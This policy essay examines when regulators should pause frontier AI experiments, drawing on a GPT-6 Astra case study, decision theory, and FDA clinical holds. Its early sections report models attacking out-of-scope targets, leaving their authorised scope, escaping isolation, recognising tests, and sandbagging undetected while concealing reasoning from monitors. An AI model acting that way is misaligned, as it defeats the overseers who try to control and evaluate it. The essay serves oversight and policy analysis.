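AISI had switched off Astra's classifiers, which are filters meant to block hacking. Customers get Astra with the filters on, and few of them set it nearly impossible hacking exercises, so these figures don't predict how often it attacks anyone in ordinary use. The test is more relevant to a developer's own laboratory, where staff do run such exercises with the safeguards off.

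It is also unclear whether Astra knew that the targets were imaginary. It often considered the possibility and sometimes identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nobody could be hurt, the results exaggerate the danger. But models from other companies have attacked real systems after wrongly deciding that they were simulated. AISI had also seen agents attack real targets in the July tests, when they took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 recorded actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Those tests show that such behaviour can occur outside a simulation, but they do not give a rate for Astra.

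### GPT-6.1 Astra and stops based on behaviour

In late September OpenAI shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news report on AISI's findings, links the decision to doubts about whether existing safeguards would be enough for future models.

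OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra's successor because of what it did in tests. Capability alone cannot explain the decision, since OpenAI had released Astra at the Critical level, the highest in its framework, and could have released a successor of similar ability under the same safeguards. The framework allows for such a decision because it lists attempts to escape a container or lie to the user as evidence against a claim that a model reliably follows instructions.

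When a halt should end depends on the danger that prompted it. If the worry is that criminals could misuse a model's skill, the developer can restrict access and leave the model as it is. If the model ignores limits, restricting customers' access does little to protect the developer's own network, and the natural time to end the halt is when a retrained model passes new tests. Those tests would have to differ from the ones the model failed before, because the developer might have trained it only to pass those.

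Evidence of how a model behaves is also more alarming than evidence of what it can do, because predicting an accident from it requires one fewer assumption. But the public evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra is thin. A government could not have based an order on press reports that described neither the tests nor the failure rate.

### How far to trust the tests

The tests of Astra's behaviour gave conflicting results. OpenAI placed tempting targets next to the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the test behind the July attack, to see whether a model would attack them when it could not solve its task. It also replayed in simulation more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and counted serious unauthorised actions. AISI later ran a separate test of ability, Zero Energy, in which a model had to take over a simulated company network.

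| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks on targets planted near hard tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% of runs | None |
| Serious unauthorised actions in replayed staff tasks | OpenAI | 73 of 54,218 | 34 of 54,218 |
| Out-of-scope supply-chain attacks | AISI | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| Takeover of the Zero Energy network | AISI | No runs | All 11 completed runs |

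Astra behaved much better than Sol in OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI called it its most aligned model to date, but it did several times worse than Sol in AISI's supply-chain test. Both results can be true because the tests presented different opportunities to misbehave. Training that penalised cheating may have improved Astra's behaviour towards the planted targets but not towards open-source projects on the internet. On 9 September OpenAI revised the system card to stress that finding no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. An official who had seen only OpenAI's results would have missed the more worrying behaviour.

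A developer that tests its own product has an interest in the result. OpenAI's Critical finding is somewhat credible despite this, because it led to delays and restrictions, although announcing that a model is very good at hacking also advertises the model.

Apollo Research, an outside tester that studies deception by AI models, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness that it was being evaluated in 50.6 per cent of samples. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. A model may behave better than it otherwise would if it recognises a test, or worse if it recognises that a situation is simulated.

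A model that recognizes it is being tested can distort tests of ability too. OpenAI found that when Astra was told to underperform, it could do so without its monitors noticing. It was also less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating thoughts in its written reasoning. OpenAI has not reported that Astra hid its abilities without being told to. Even so, a low score from such a model is weak evidence that it is harmless, while a working attack on a hardened browser is strong evidence of its ability.

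Ordinary under-testing can also understate what a model can do. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to defeat every model released in 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run and that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in all 12. Neither model had a planted route to follow. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that more computation, better tools or a human guide could improve these results.

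The exercise is the closest thing to outside confirmation that Astra is Critical, because AISI gave the models only a goal and they devised new techniques to reach it. The confirmation is partial because no security staff defended the network, some standard Windows protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The confirmation also came three months after Astra's release.

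To base a halt on such tests, a government would need access to the model during training, with its safeguards off and its reasoning visible, for much longer than three days. It would need the complete record of runs, including failed ones, and a second team able to repeat the decisive tests. It would also have to test the safeguards, since a result obtained without them cannot justify restricting a version that has them. Finally, it would need a secure place to do this work, as AISI learned in July.

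### Safety cases for training

A developer could present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three arguments that safety cases for frontier AI typically use: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

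On 1 September, OpenAI gave up the argument that Astra was safe because it lacked dangerous capabilities. Its argument that it can control the model relies on isolation and monitoring. Isolation had failed in July and the model's reasoning had since become harder to monitor, though OpenAI had strengthened both defences. To argue that Astra behaves well, OpenAI has to explain AISI's results as well as its own. An inspector should have asked about these points, though they do not prove that continued training was too dangerous.

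A safety case for *training* has an extra difficulty because the model does not exist yet. In August OpenAI dealt with this by doing smaller training runs and tests before starting its largest reinforcement learning run. A regulator could require the same in stages, with a written case and new tests on the partly trained model before each large increase in scale. The developer would then have to justify only the next step, so it could gather evidence without first proving the finished model safe. OpenAI decided to restart on 28 August without publishing a case that outsiders could check.

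### Whether voluntary stops are enough

OpenAI halted lawful work on Astra without being ordered to, which is good evidence that voluntary stops can happen, but weaker evidence that they will happen when stopping means losing to a rival. Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

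In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company wanted to avoid slowing its development, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for this change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it and build the dangerous model anyway, with worse safeguards. But under such a rule, no company would pause when several are level, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

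Other companies' commitments were already vague before Anthropic's change. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34 per cent. Many companies wrote only that they "may consider" steps such as pausing. The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promised.

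California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own published framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. When the law enforces a company's own promises, the company can reduce its exposure by promising less. To prevent this, the law would have to set minimum promises, including which findings require a stop and what evidence is needed to resume.

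If a government ordered every developer in its country to pause, Anthropic could no longer cite domestic competition as a reason not to, though foreign rivals would remain. As in July, officials would be slower than the company, which announced its restrictions on Astra within a day of reaching its conclusion. The law could keep that speed by requiring the developer to stop first and report immediately. A regulator could then decide whether the evidence was good enough to restart.

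## Weighing a mistaken halt against a mistaken permission

A government deciding whether an experiment may continue can make two mistakes. A mistaken halt stops an experiment that would have done no serious harm, and a mistaken permission allows one that goes on to do serious harm. Unless the evidence improves, the government can make fewer mistakes of one kind only by making more of the other, so it has to compare their consequences.

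### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that an experiment will cause serious harm if it goes ahead, and L the size of the loss if it does. Let e be the share of that loss that a halt would avert, and C the cost of the halt. A government that allows the experiment can expect to lose p × L on average. A government that halts it pays C for certain, and can still expect to lose the part of the harm that the halt fails to avert, which is p × (1 − e) × L. Halting is the cheaper choice when

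p × e × L > C

The American judge Learned Hand used much the same comparison in 1947 to decide whether the owner of a barge had been negligent.

Officials can easily overlook e, which reflects how effectively a halt averts harm. A 30-day pause only delays a dangerous training run if the company restarts the same run on day 31. The pause averts harm only if somebody uses the time to find and repair the fault, or to prepare for the consequences. e is also low if a rival is about to run the same experiment, or if copies of the model keep running elsewhere.

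A halt leaves chips and staff idle, delays benefits to the public, and may create new dangers. It may also lead other developers to abandon projects that they expect a government to stop. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites some evidence of this from medicine, where Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability.

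### A worked example

Suppose a test of a half-trained model flags its training run as dangerous. One in a thousand runs of this kind causes a serious accident. The test flags 90 per cent of dangerous runs and 5 per cent of safe ones.

Out of 100,000 such runs, 100 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 safe runs. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged runs, or about 1.8 per cent, would be dangerous. A flagged run is nearly 18 times as likely to be dangerous as it was before the test, but it is still almost certainly safe.

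If an accident would cost $20 billion, the expected loss is about $354 million. The government could pause the run for 30 days, which would cost $200 million, or cancel it, which would cost $10 billion.

| Measure | Cost | Expected loss averted | Result | Probability of harm needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30-day pause, fully effective | $0.2 billion | $0.354 billion | Passes | 1% |
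| 30-day pause, half effective | $0.2 billion | $0.177 billion | Fails | 2% |
| Cancellation, fully effective | $10 billion | $0.354 billion | Fails | 50% |

Without the alarm, the expected loss would have been only $20 million, and even the fully effective pause would have failed.

Nobody knows p this precisely for a frontier experiment. But officials can calculate the probability at which a measure breaks even, C ÷ (e × L), and judge from the evidence whether the actual probability is higher or lower. The break-even probability is in effect the standard of proof that the stakes justify. It is 50 per cent for cancelling this run, the threshold for the legal standard "more likely than not", but only 1 per cent for a pause that works. OpenAI's very low "cannot rule out" standard was therefore reasonable for the temporary measures it took on Astra. A statute that set one standard of proof for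 every kind of halt would be too strict for short pauses or too lax for bans.

The invented test's main weakness is its false alarms. Even if it flagged every dangerous run, an alarm would mean only a 2 per cent chance of danger. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of safe runs instead of 5 per cent, an alarm would mean about an 8 per cent chance, enough to justify even the half-effective pause. More tests would also help, provided their errors had different causes. A second alarm from an independent test of the same quality would raise the probability to about 24 per cent, and a third to about 85 per cent, enough to justify cancellation. Repeating the same test three times would achieve much less, because a flaw that caused one false alarm would probably cause the others.

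The case for the fully effective pause also depends on a cheap repair. If the only remedy for a dangerous run is to cancel it, the government must add a 1.8 per cent chance of losing $10 billion, about $177 million, to the cost of the pause. The total is then $377 million, slightly more than the expected loss of $354 million, so the pause is not worth its cost. An official who orders a pause should therefore know in advance what the company will do if an investigation confirms the danger.

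### When to stop, proceed or wait for evidence

In the example, the test either raises an alarm or doesn't. Real tests produce scores, and somebody has to decide which scores should raise an alarm. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies signal detection theory to this choice. Engineers developed the theory for problems such as deciding whether a faint blip on a radar screen is an aircraft.

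The regulator first calculates how much more often a given result occurs in dangerous cases than in safe ones. For the alarm above, this ratio is 90 per cent divided by 5 per cent, or 18. The regulator should act if the ratio exceeds a threshold, which is the odds that the activity is safe, multiplied by the cost of a mistaken halt and divided by the extra loss from a mistaken permission. For the fully effective pause, the odds are 999 to 1, a mistaken halt wastes $0.2 billion, and a mistaken permission costs $19.8 billion more than pausing would have. The threshold is therefore about 10, so the alarm justifies the pause. It does not justify the half-effective pause, which has a threshold of about 20, or cancellation, which has a threshold of 999. These results match the table because the two methods are algebraically the same.

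The threshold also determines whether the regulator should wait for a test. If a mistaken permission would be vastly worse than a mistaken halt, the threshold is so low that almost any result would exceed it, and the regulator should stop the activity immediately. The regulator should let the activity proceed if a mistaken halt would be vastly worse, because no realistic result would reach the threshold. Between these extremes, where the fully effective pause falls, the result could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor.

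The width of the middle zone depends on how well the tests separate dangerous cases from safe ones. If the tests are worthless, waiting for their results is pointless, and even a small difference in expected losses is a reason to stop or proceed. Kaivanto uses this to explain why the politics of AI might polarise. People who distrust the science ignore the tests and rely on their own estimates of the losses, so some demand a ban and others no restrictions. He admits that his model cannot settle these disputes, because interest groups will contest nearly every number in it.

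He is more confident about regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm may test a product under supervision for a limited time and on a limited scale. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority made them popular for financial products in 2016, and by 2024 there were 142 active sandboxes worldwide. A sandbox keeps a product in the middle zone by limiting the damage a mistaken permission can do while the regulator learns how much harm the product actually causes.

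Kaivanto doubts that sandboxes can work for foundation models, the general-purpose models from which developers build chatbots and agents. People can use such a model for almost anything, including crimes its developer never considered, so a regulator can't list the possible interventions or work out how bad each mistake would be. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that risk frameworks built on the precautionary principle suit these models badly, and that governments should write rules for specific applications instead.

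Both arguments are stronger for released models than for experiments. A hacking test has a known purpose and setting, so officials can at least estimate how it might go wrong. They would have to allow for an escape like the one in July, but they can inspect the test's isolation beforehand. Rules for specific applications are of little use here because a half-trained model has no applications yet.

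### Option value and learning

The basic rule treats each decision as final, though a government can often decide again when it knows more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this problem for wild land. A developer who waits can still build later, but nobody can restore a wilderness once building begins. If people expect to learn more about the land's value, they should be more reluctant to build now than a simple comparison of costs and benefits would suggest. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping the choice open.

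Kaivanto counts the loss of option value as part of the harm of a mistaken permission. A pause has option value only if somebody investigates and learns something in the meantime. He also cites work by Christian Gollier and colleagues, who found that greater uncertainty justifies greater caution only under particular assumptions about people's attitudes to risk or about how the risks are distributed.

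In frontier AI, option value favours short pauses over both permission and cancellation. A company that pauses a training run can save the partly trained model and continue later, but it cannot undo the theft of a model's weights. Cancellation may also be hard to reverse if the team disperses or a less careful rival takes the lead.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to how quickly AI should spread through the economy. They model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and find that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. If the damage could be large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, since society has more to lose by adopting it before understanding its risks. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing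 down AI*, they tentatively favour combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions in particular sectors.

Gans points out that in this model society learns by waiting, as if scientists could discover every harm in a laboratory. He assumes instead that harms appear only when people use the technology, and that wider use reveals them sooner. Suppose a technology brings benefits worth $1 billion a year, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it also does $4 billion of damage a year. The expected loss in the first year is $200 million, so a government that could learn nothing would forbid it. Now suppose a year of full use reveals whether the technology is harmful. The government would then withdraw a harmful technology, but there is a 70 per cent chance that it is harmless and brings another $1 billion of benefits in the second year. Over two years, ignoring interest, the expected gain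 is $500 million, so the government's uncertainty is a reason to allow the technology.

That conclusion depends on being able to withdraw the technology. If nobody could stop using it after the first year, the harm, which has a 30 per cent chance of occurring, would cause a net loss of $3 billion in the second year as well, and the expected gain of $500 million would become an expected loss of $400 million. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, an optimistic government should slow down, while a mildly pessimistic one may still want to start on a small scale in order to learn. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he argues for more small-scale experiments instead of pausing AI development.

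The two models differ mainly in where people learn about harms. Two of the harms that Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* mentions, misinformation and disruption to schools, are hard to study without real users. But OpenAI showed with Astra, before its release, that the ability to hack a browser can be studied without them. For that sort of danger, a government could delay release while researchers continued to learn in the laboratory. Stopping the laboratory tests too would be harder to defend on these grounds, because it would delay the learning as well as the harm.

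Neither model is about research itself, and Gans sets catastrophic risks aside. He also treats the absence of observed harm as evidence that the technology is safe. That evidence is weaker for an AI system that can recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

In *Regulation with Experimentation* (2022), Emeric Henry, Marco Loseto and Marco Ottaviani model a firm that experiments before introducing a product, with everyone continuing to learn from its use afterwards. The government can require approval in advance, order withdrawal later, or make the firm pay for harm. They conclude that any approval requirement should be lenient. They argue that liability should not apply to activities that greatly benefit others, since it would discourage them, but that it can restrain excessive experimentation where those benefits are small.

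The case for lenient approval is good when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because an authority can order the developer to switch it off. The case is weak if the model's weights are already public. It is also weak if the danger is a cyberattack that takes two days, as the July attack did, because an order to withdraw the model would come too late.

### When nobody knows the probability

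For some dangers, officials can't tell whether the probability is above or below the break-even point. A scientist may report a tiny probability, but the argument behind it may contain a mistake, as critics have said of safety claims about particle colliders. Some philosophers therefore propose maximin, which compares only the options' worst outcomes.

In the invented case, the worst outcome is a loss of $20 billion under permission, $10 billion under cancellation and $0.2 billion under a fully effective pause, so maximin selects the pause. But if the pause would only halve the damage, its worst outcome is a loss of $10.2 billion, and maximin selects cancellation. The government would then spend an extra $9.8 billion for certain to be $0.2 billion better off in an unlikely disaster.

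Stephen Gardiner's conditions for using maximin are meant to prevent this kind of result. One is that the decision-makers care little about what they give up. A government might care little about 30 days of delay, but hardly anyone is indifferent to $10 billion, so the conditions can support a pause but rule out cancellation. The rejected option must also have an unacceptable outcome, such as human extinction. A rich country could bear a $20 billion loss. And because the threat must be realistic, officials still need some evidence that this experiment could lead to the disaster, even if they can't estimate the probability.

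Precautions can be dangerous too, which is why Cass Sunstein calls strong precaution paralysing. The international phase-out of CFCs, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, is a mild example. Kaivanto, drawing on work by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, notes that some substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Some substitutes also warm the climate.

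Kaivanto's answer is to count a precaution's own dangers against it, which works if somebody can estimate them. The philosopher Daniel Steel offers an answer in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that doesn't require exact probabilities. He argues that a government must apply the same standard to the precaution as to the activity it restricts. If the precaution fails by that standard, the government can't use the precautionary principle to justify it.

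Suppose a government requires precautions whenever there is credible evidence that an action could cause losses of $5 billion or more. The training run meets that condition. Cancelling it would cost $10 billion, so the same rule forbids cancellation. The pause would cost $0.2 billion, so it is allowed unless there is equally credible evidence that pausing could cause losses of $5 billion. This answers the objection that precaution always forbids everything, but a government could still choose its threshold to get the outcome it wanted. A threshold of $15 billion, for example, would no longer rule out cancellation. Steel adds that governments should prefer acceptable precautions with fewer harmful side effects, which would again favour the pause if it worked equally well.

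The most difficult cases involve extinction, because some people treat that loss as infinite. Multiplying an infinite L by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, so the basic rule would halt every experiment with any chance of causing extinction. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, reply that the benefits may be just as large, since powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. With infinite stakes on both sides, the rule can't determine whether to halt. Winter and Bullock also doubt that restrictions in democracies would lower the total risk, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research.

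Steel's test is useful because it applies to both claims. A government that wants evidence that an experiment could lead to catastrophe should want equally good evidence that halting it would help a dangerous rival. It may have better evidence for one claim than for the other. For example, delaying one training run by a month is unlikely to decide a contest between great powers, but a permanent ban might.

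### Radical optionality and its critics

Winter and Bullock would rather improve the government's knowledge before it faces such a choice. Their strategy of radical optionality rests on four assumptions: AI could transform society within ten years, nobody knows what form this will take, a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and officials need years to prepare to provide it.

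Preparation can take little work for companies. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five developers would each have emailed the government every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

Whistleblower protection is especially relevant to experiments that break no law. California law protects most developers' employees when they report a violation, but an employee who knows of a dangerous, lawful experiment has no violation to report. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects staff who warn of catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. Winter and Bullock support a federal bill, introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, that would cover reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety.

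They also want agencies to be able to update legal definitions. An earlier California bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its leading system. The bill's $100 million threshold would have been out of date almost immediately.

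These measures would improve the numbers in the basic rule. Reports and whistleblowers give officials a better estimate of p, and expert staff can design a pause that averts more of the harm or an order narrow enough to do less damage. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation, since even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the money. This is the weakest part of their argument, because the same calculation can justify nearly any expense if the stakes are large enough. They concede that a similar argument for precaution, based on catastrophic harm, is sound in theory but doubt that it has obvious implications for AI policy, and the same doubt applies to their own argument.

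Libertarians fear that the government would overuse its new capacity, and Winter and Bullock rely on elected politicians to prevent this. A reader commenting on Bullock's shorter article doubts whether American agencies can do the job he gives them. The reader points to a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026 that ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence from the president, and argues that it will be very hard to build an expert staff there. If so, more capacity might increase political interference without improving judgement.

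People who favour strict regulation object that preparation does not stop anything. Bullock accepts that his proposal will not satisfy anyone confident that restrictions would do more good than harm, but he argues that they should still prefer it to the present situation. The objection is strongest for emergencies. Winter and Bullock leave out a large expansion of emergency powers because a government could use them to punish opponents or entrench itself. A government that followed their advice might therefore learn of a dangerous experiment and have no legal power to stop it. Congress could then pass a law, but they note that it enacted only 27 in all of 2023.

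Their essay contains a partial remedy, the "if-then" rule, which takes effect only when a specified event occurs. A legislature could decide in advance that an agent's escape onto an outside network triggers a short pause in the test, and that a longer halt requires stronger evidence. Officials would have a limited power ready for an emergency, and lawmakers would have weighed a mistaken halt against a mistaken permission without time pressure.

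## Clinical holds: how the US drug regulator stops trials

American drug law already gives a regulator a limited power to halt research. Anyone who wants to try a new drug on people in the United States must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application describing the drug, the animal tests and the planned trial. If the agency does not object within 30 days, the trial may begin. It objects by issuing a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends one already under way. The agency can issue a hold even if the sponsor (the company or researcher responsible for the trial) has not broken any rule.

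### Grounds for a hold

Drug trials run in phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, often in a few dozen healthy volunteers, while Phases 2 and 3 test whether the drug works in growing numbers of patients. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) gives five grounds for stopping a Phase 1 trial:

- participants face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury";
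- the investigators lack the training or experience to run the trial;
- the brochure that tells investigators about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
- the application contains too little information to assess the risks;
- the drug is for a life-threatening disease, and the sponsor has excluded men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring.

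All five grounds also apply to Phases 2 and 3. In those phases, the FDA may also stop a trial whose plan is clearly too poor to meet its objectives, because such a trial exposes patients to risk but produces little knowledge. An AI law could include the same ground for hazardous tests.

The first ground requires a finding of danger, but the regulation does not specify how probable the harm must be. In practice the FDA can act on very little evidence. In January 2026 it put two Regenxbio gene therapies on hold after a preliminary analysis of a single tumour in one participant, according to BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'*.

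Under the fourth ground, the FDA can stop a trial without finding any danger if the sponsor has not supplied enough evidence to judge the risk of that trial at that dose. The sponsor has to supply the evidence, as strong precaution requires, but does not have to prove that the drug is safe. Animal results support a small dose in a few people, and results from those people support the next step. A developer therefore does not need a trial's results to get permission to run it.

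### From the order to the restart

A full hold stops every trial under an application. A partial hold stops only some of them, or one part of a trial's plan, according to *IND Clinical Holds* (2018) in the FDA's staff manual. When a running trial goes on hold, it may not enrol anyone new, and patients normally stop taking the drug. The FDA can let them continue if stopping would endanger them.

Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA must try to settle the problem with the sponsor before imposing a hold. In guidance from 2000, the agency reported that discussion resolves most potential holds. If discussion fails, the director of the responsible review division decides whether to impose the hold, and can give the order by telephone. The FDA must send written reasons within 30 days, and its manual requires the letter to list the steps the sponsor must take to have the hold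 lifted.

Once the sponsor has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to lift, change or keep the hold. If the answer is incomplete, the FDA should notify the sponsor within 14 days, and the 30-day period does not begin. The trial stays stopped even if the FDA misses its deadline, whereas a new trial can start if the FDA does not respond. This difference is sensible because the FDA has already identified a specific problem with the halted trial.

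A sponsor can ask for reconsideration or go to court. Regenxbio sued over an earlier hold in November 2019, complaining that the FDA had given no reasoned explanation, and the agency lifted the hold two months later. If all the trials under an application remain on hold for a year, the FDA may classify it as inactive. To terminate an application, the FDA must normally first propose doing so and let the sponsor respond. A temporary hold is thus quicker and easier to impose than permanent termination, which is appropriate because the more burdensome order should require stronger proof.

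### How often holds happen and how long they last

In fiscal year 2013 the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 new applications and put 125 of them (8.9 per cent) on hold within the first 30 days. More than half of the 125 became active within a year. The most common problems were with manufacturing and quality control.

Holds later became more frequent. The drug centre issued 380 in fiscal year 2022 (259 full and 121 partial), according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023). That was almost double the 198 issued in 2012. FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic INDs with Activity* lists 15,124 active applications for 2025, so if the number of holds has stayed about the same, there is still only roughly one a year for every 40 applications.

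The public knows less about how long holds last, because it usually learns of them from sponsors. A study of the 33 holds that companies announced on gene and cell therapies between 2020 and 2022 found that the FDA had lifted about 80 per cent, after an average of 6.2 months. The average for all 33 will be longer if the remaining holds lasted more than 6.2 months, and announced holds may not be typical.

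Critics think the FDA uses the power too freely. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that some trials never come off hold, despite several rounds of questions. He also reported suspicions that reviewers ask questions at the end of the 30 days to gain time. Peter Marks, who then ran the agency's biologics centre, attributed the many holds on gene and cell therapies partly to inexperienced sponsors and incomplete applications. Both explanations may be right. The agency can issue a hold whenever it needs more time, so the 30-day limit puts little pressure on it.

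Sponsors can also take their trials abroad. In June 2026 the US government announced Operation Trialblazer, which aims to speed up early trials and bring more of them back to the country. *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026) reports that the pilot will pair drugmakers with research institutions. It leaves the FDA's authority over trials unchanged, according to Mondaq's *FDA Explores Expediting Clinical Trials* (2026). Holds may not be why sponsors leave, since Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director, says in BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA’s Trialblazer rolls out* that most delays in early trials arise at the sites that run them.

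### Stopping rules fixed in advance

Most trials that end early are stopped for reasons unrelated to safety. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* classified 28,561 stopped trials and found that about 37 per cent had enrolled too few people and 3.4 per cent had stopped over safety or side effects.

Many large trials have a data monitoring committee of independent doctors and statisticians who examine the results while the trial is running. Patients and their doctors often do not know who is receiving the drug, so the committee's members may be the only people able to see that one group is dying faster. The committee advises the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop the trial, guided by rules written before the results arrive.

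Those rules have to allow for repeated looks at the data. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when the drug does nothing. If a committee applied that test at four evenly spaced looks and stopped at the first positive result, the chance of this error would rise to about 12.6 per cent.

In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed thresholds that start very high and then fall. Let z be the difference between the two groups, divided by the typical size of a difference due to chance. With K planned looks, the threshold at look number k is

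z = c × √(K ÷ k)

where c is a constant that keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent. For four looks, c is 2.024.

Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo in two equal groups. Researchers analyze the data after every 100 deaths and end the trial after 400. If the drug does nothing, about half the deaths should occur in each group. The test statistic, z, is the difference in deaths between the groups divided by the square root of total deaths.

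| Total deaths | Threshold for z | Probability of crossing it at that look if the drug does nothing | Smallest split that crosses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.05 | 0.005% | 71 to 29 |
| 200 | 2.86 | 0.4% | 121 to 79 |
| 300 | 2.34 | 1.9% | 171 to 129 |
| 400 | 2.02 | 4.3% | 221 to 179 |

The gap needed to stop the trial is 42 deaths at every look, which is a much larger share of 100 deaths than of 400. A split of 60 to 40 at the first look would pass an ordinary 5 per cent test, but the committee would continue the trial because an early lead often shrinks, and stopping then would leave doctors with an exaggerated idea of how well the drug works.

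These thresholds are for stopping a trial because the drug works. Committees often stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence. In 2017 they advised Merck to pause enrolment in two trials that added its cancer drug Keytruda to other treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The FDA then put both trials on full hold and a third on partial hold. The risk of death was about 60 per cent higher with Keytruda in one trial and about double in the other, although neither difference was statistically significant by itself. Keytruda stayed on sale for the cancers it was already approved to treat.

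A developer that tests a model repeatedly during training also risks false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe models, and the errors are independent, four tests will flag about 19 per cent of them at least once. O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds would be a poor remedy, since they assume a drug's effect stays the same while evidence accumulates. A model changes between tests, so a real alarm may follow a false one. But a developer could fix the schedule and pass marks in advance, and have outsiders read the results.

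### Jesse Gelsinger and TGN1412

Stopping rules don't protect trial participants if researchers ignore them. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a rare liver disorder that he controlled with diet and medicine, and he did not expect the trial to cure him. On 13 September researchers infused him with a virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. He had a massive immune reaction and died four days later.

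The FDA stopped the trial, and in January 2000 it stopped all the human trials run by the university's gene therapy institute. The agency found that earlier participants had suffered serious liver reactions. Under the trial's own rules, the researchers should have stopped and consulted the FDA at that point. They had the warning and let the work continue, as people at OpenAI did in June 2026. A regulator that relies on sponsors to report such warnings also needs inspectors who can check the sponsors' records. The FDA now also uses holds after misconduct by clinical investigators, because its other penalties may come too late to protect participants.

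The British regulator had approved the TGN1412 trial, in which six healthy men at a London hospital received the first human doses of an antibody in March 2006. Its makers hoped it would treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. Two others received a placebo. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that monkeys had tolerated. The researchers gave the infusions about ten minutes apart, so all six men had received the drug before the first became seriously ill. They suffered multiple organ failure, and although all six survived, one lost parts of his fingers and toes. Scientists later found that some of the monkeys' immune cells lacked the molecule that the drug acts on in people, which is probably why the drug had seemed safe in monkeys.

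Later that year, a British expert group recommended that researchers give a high-risk new drug to one person first and wait before treating the next. It also recommended basing starting doses on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, as well as on what animals can tolerate. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* now lists dosing everyone at once as an example of a reason for a hold, if the product has a high potential for an unpredictable acute reaction.

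Dosing the volunteers one at a time would probably have limited the injuries to one man, even though nobody had foreseen the reaction. AI developers could also run a few closely watched agents before starting thousands, but they would miss some dangers. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents shared discoveries on a message board, and one agent alone might have done nothing alarming. Drug trials have a similar weakness, because a side effect that affects one person in 10,000 will almost never appear in the first volunteer.

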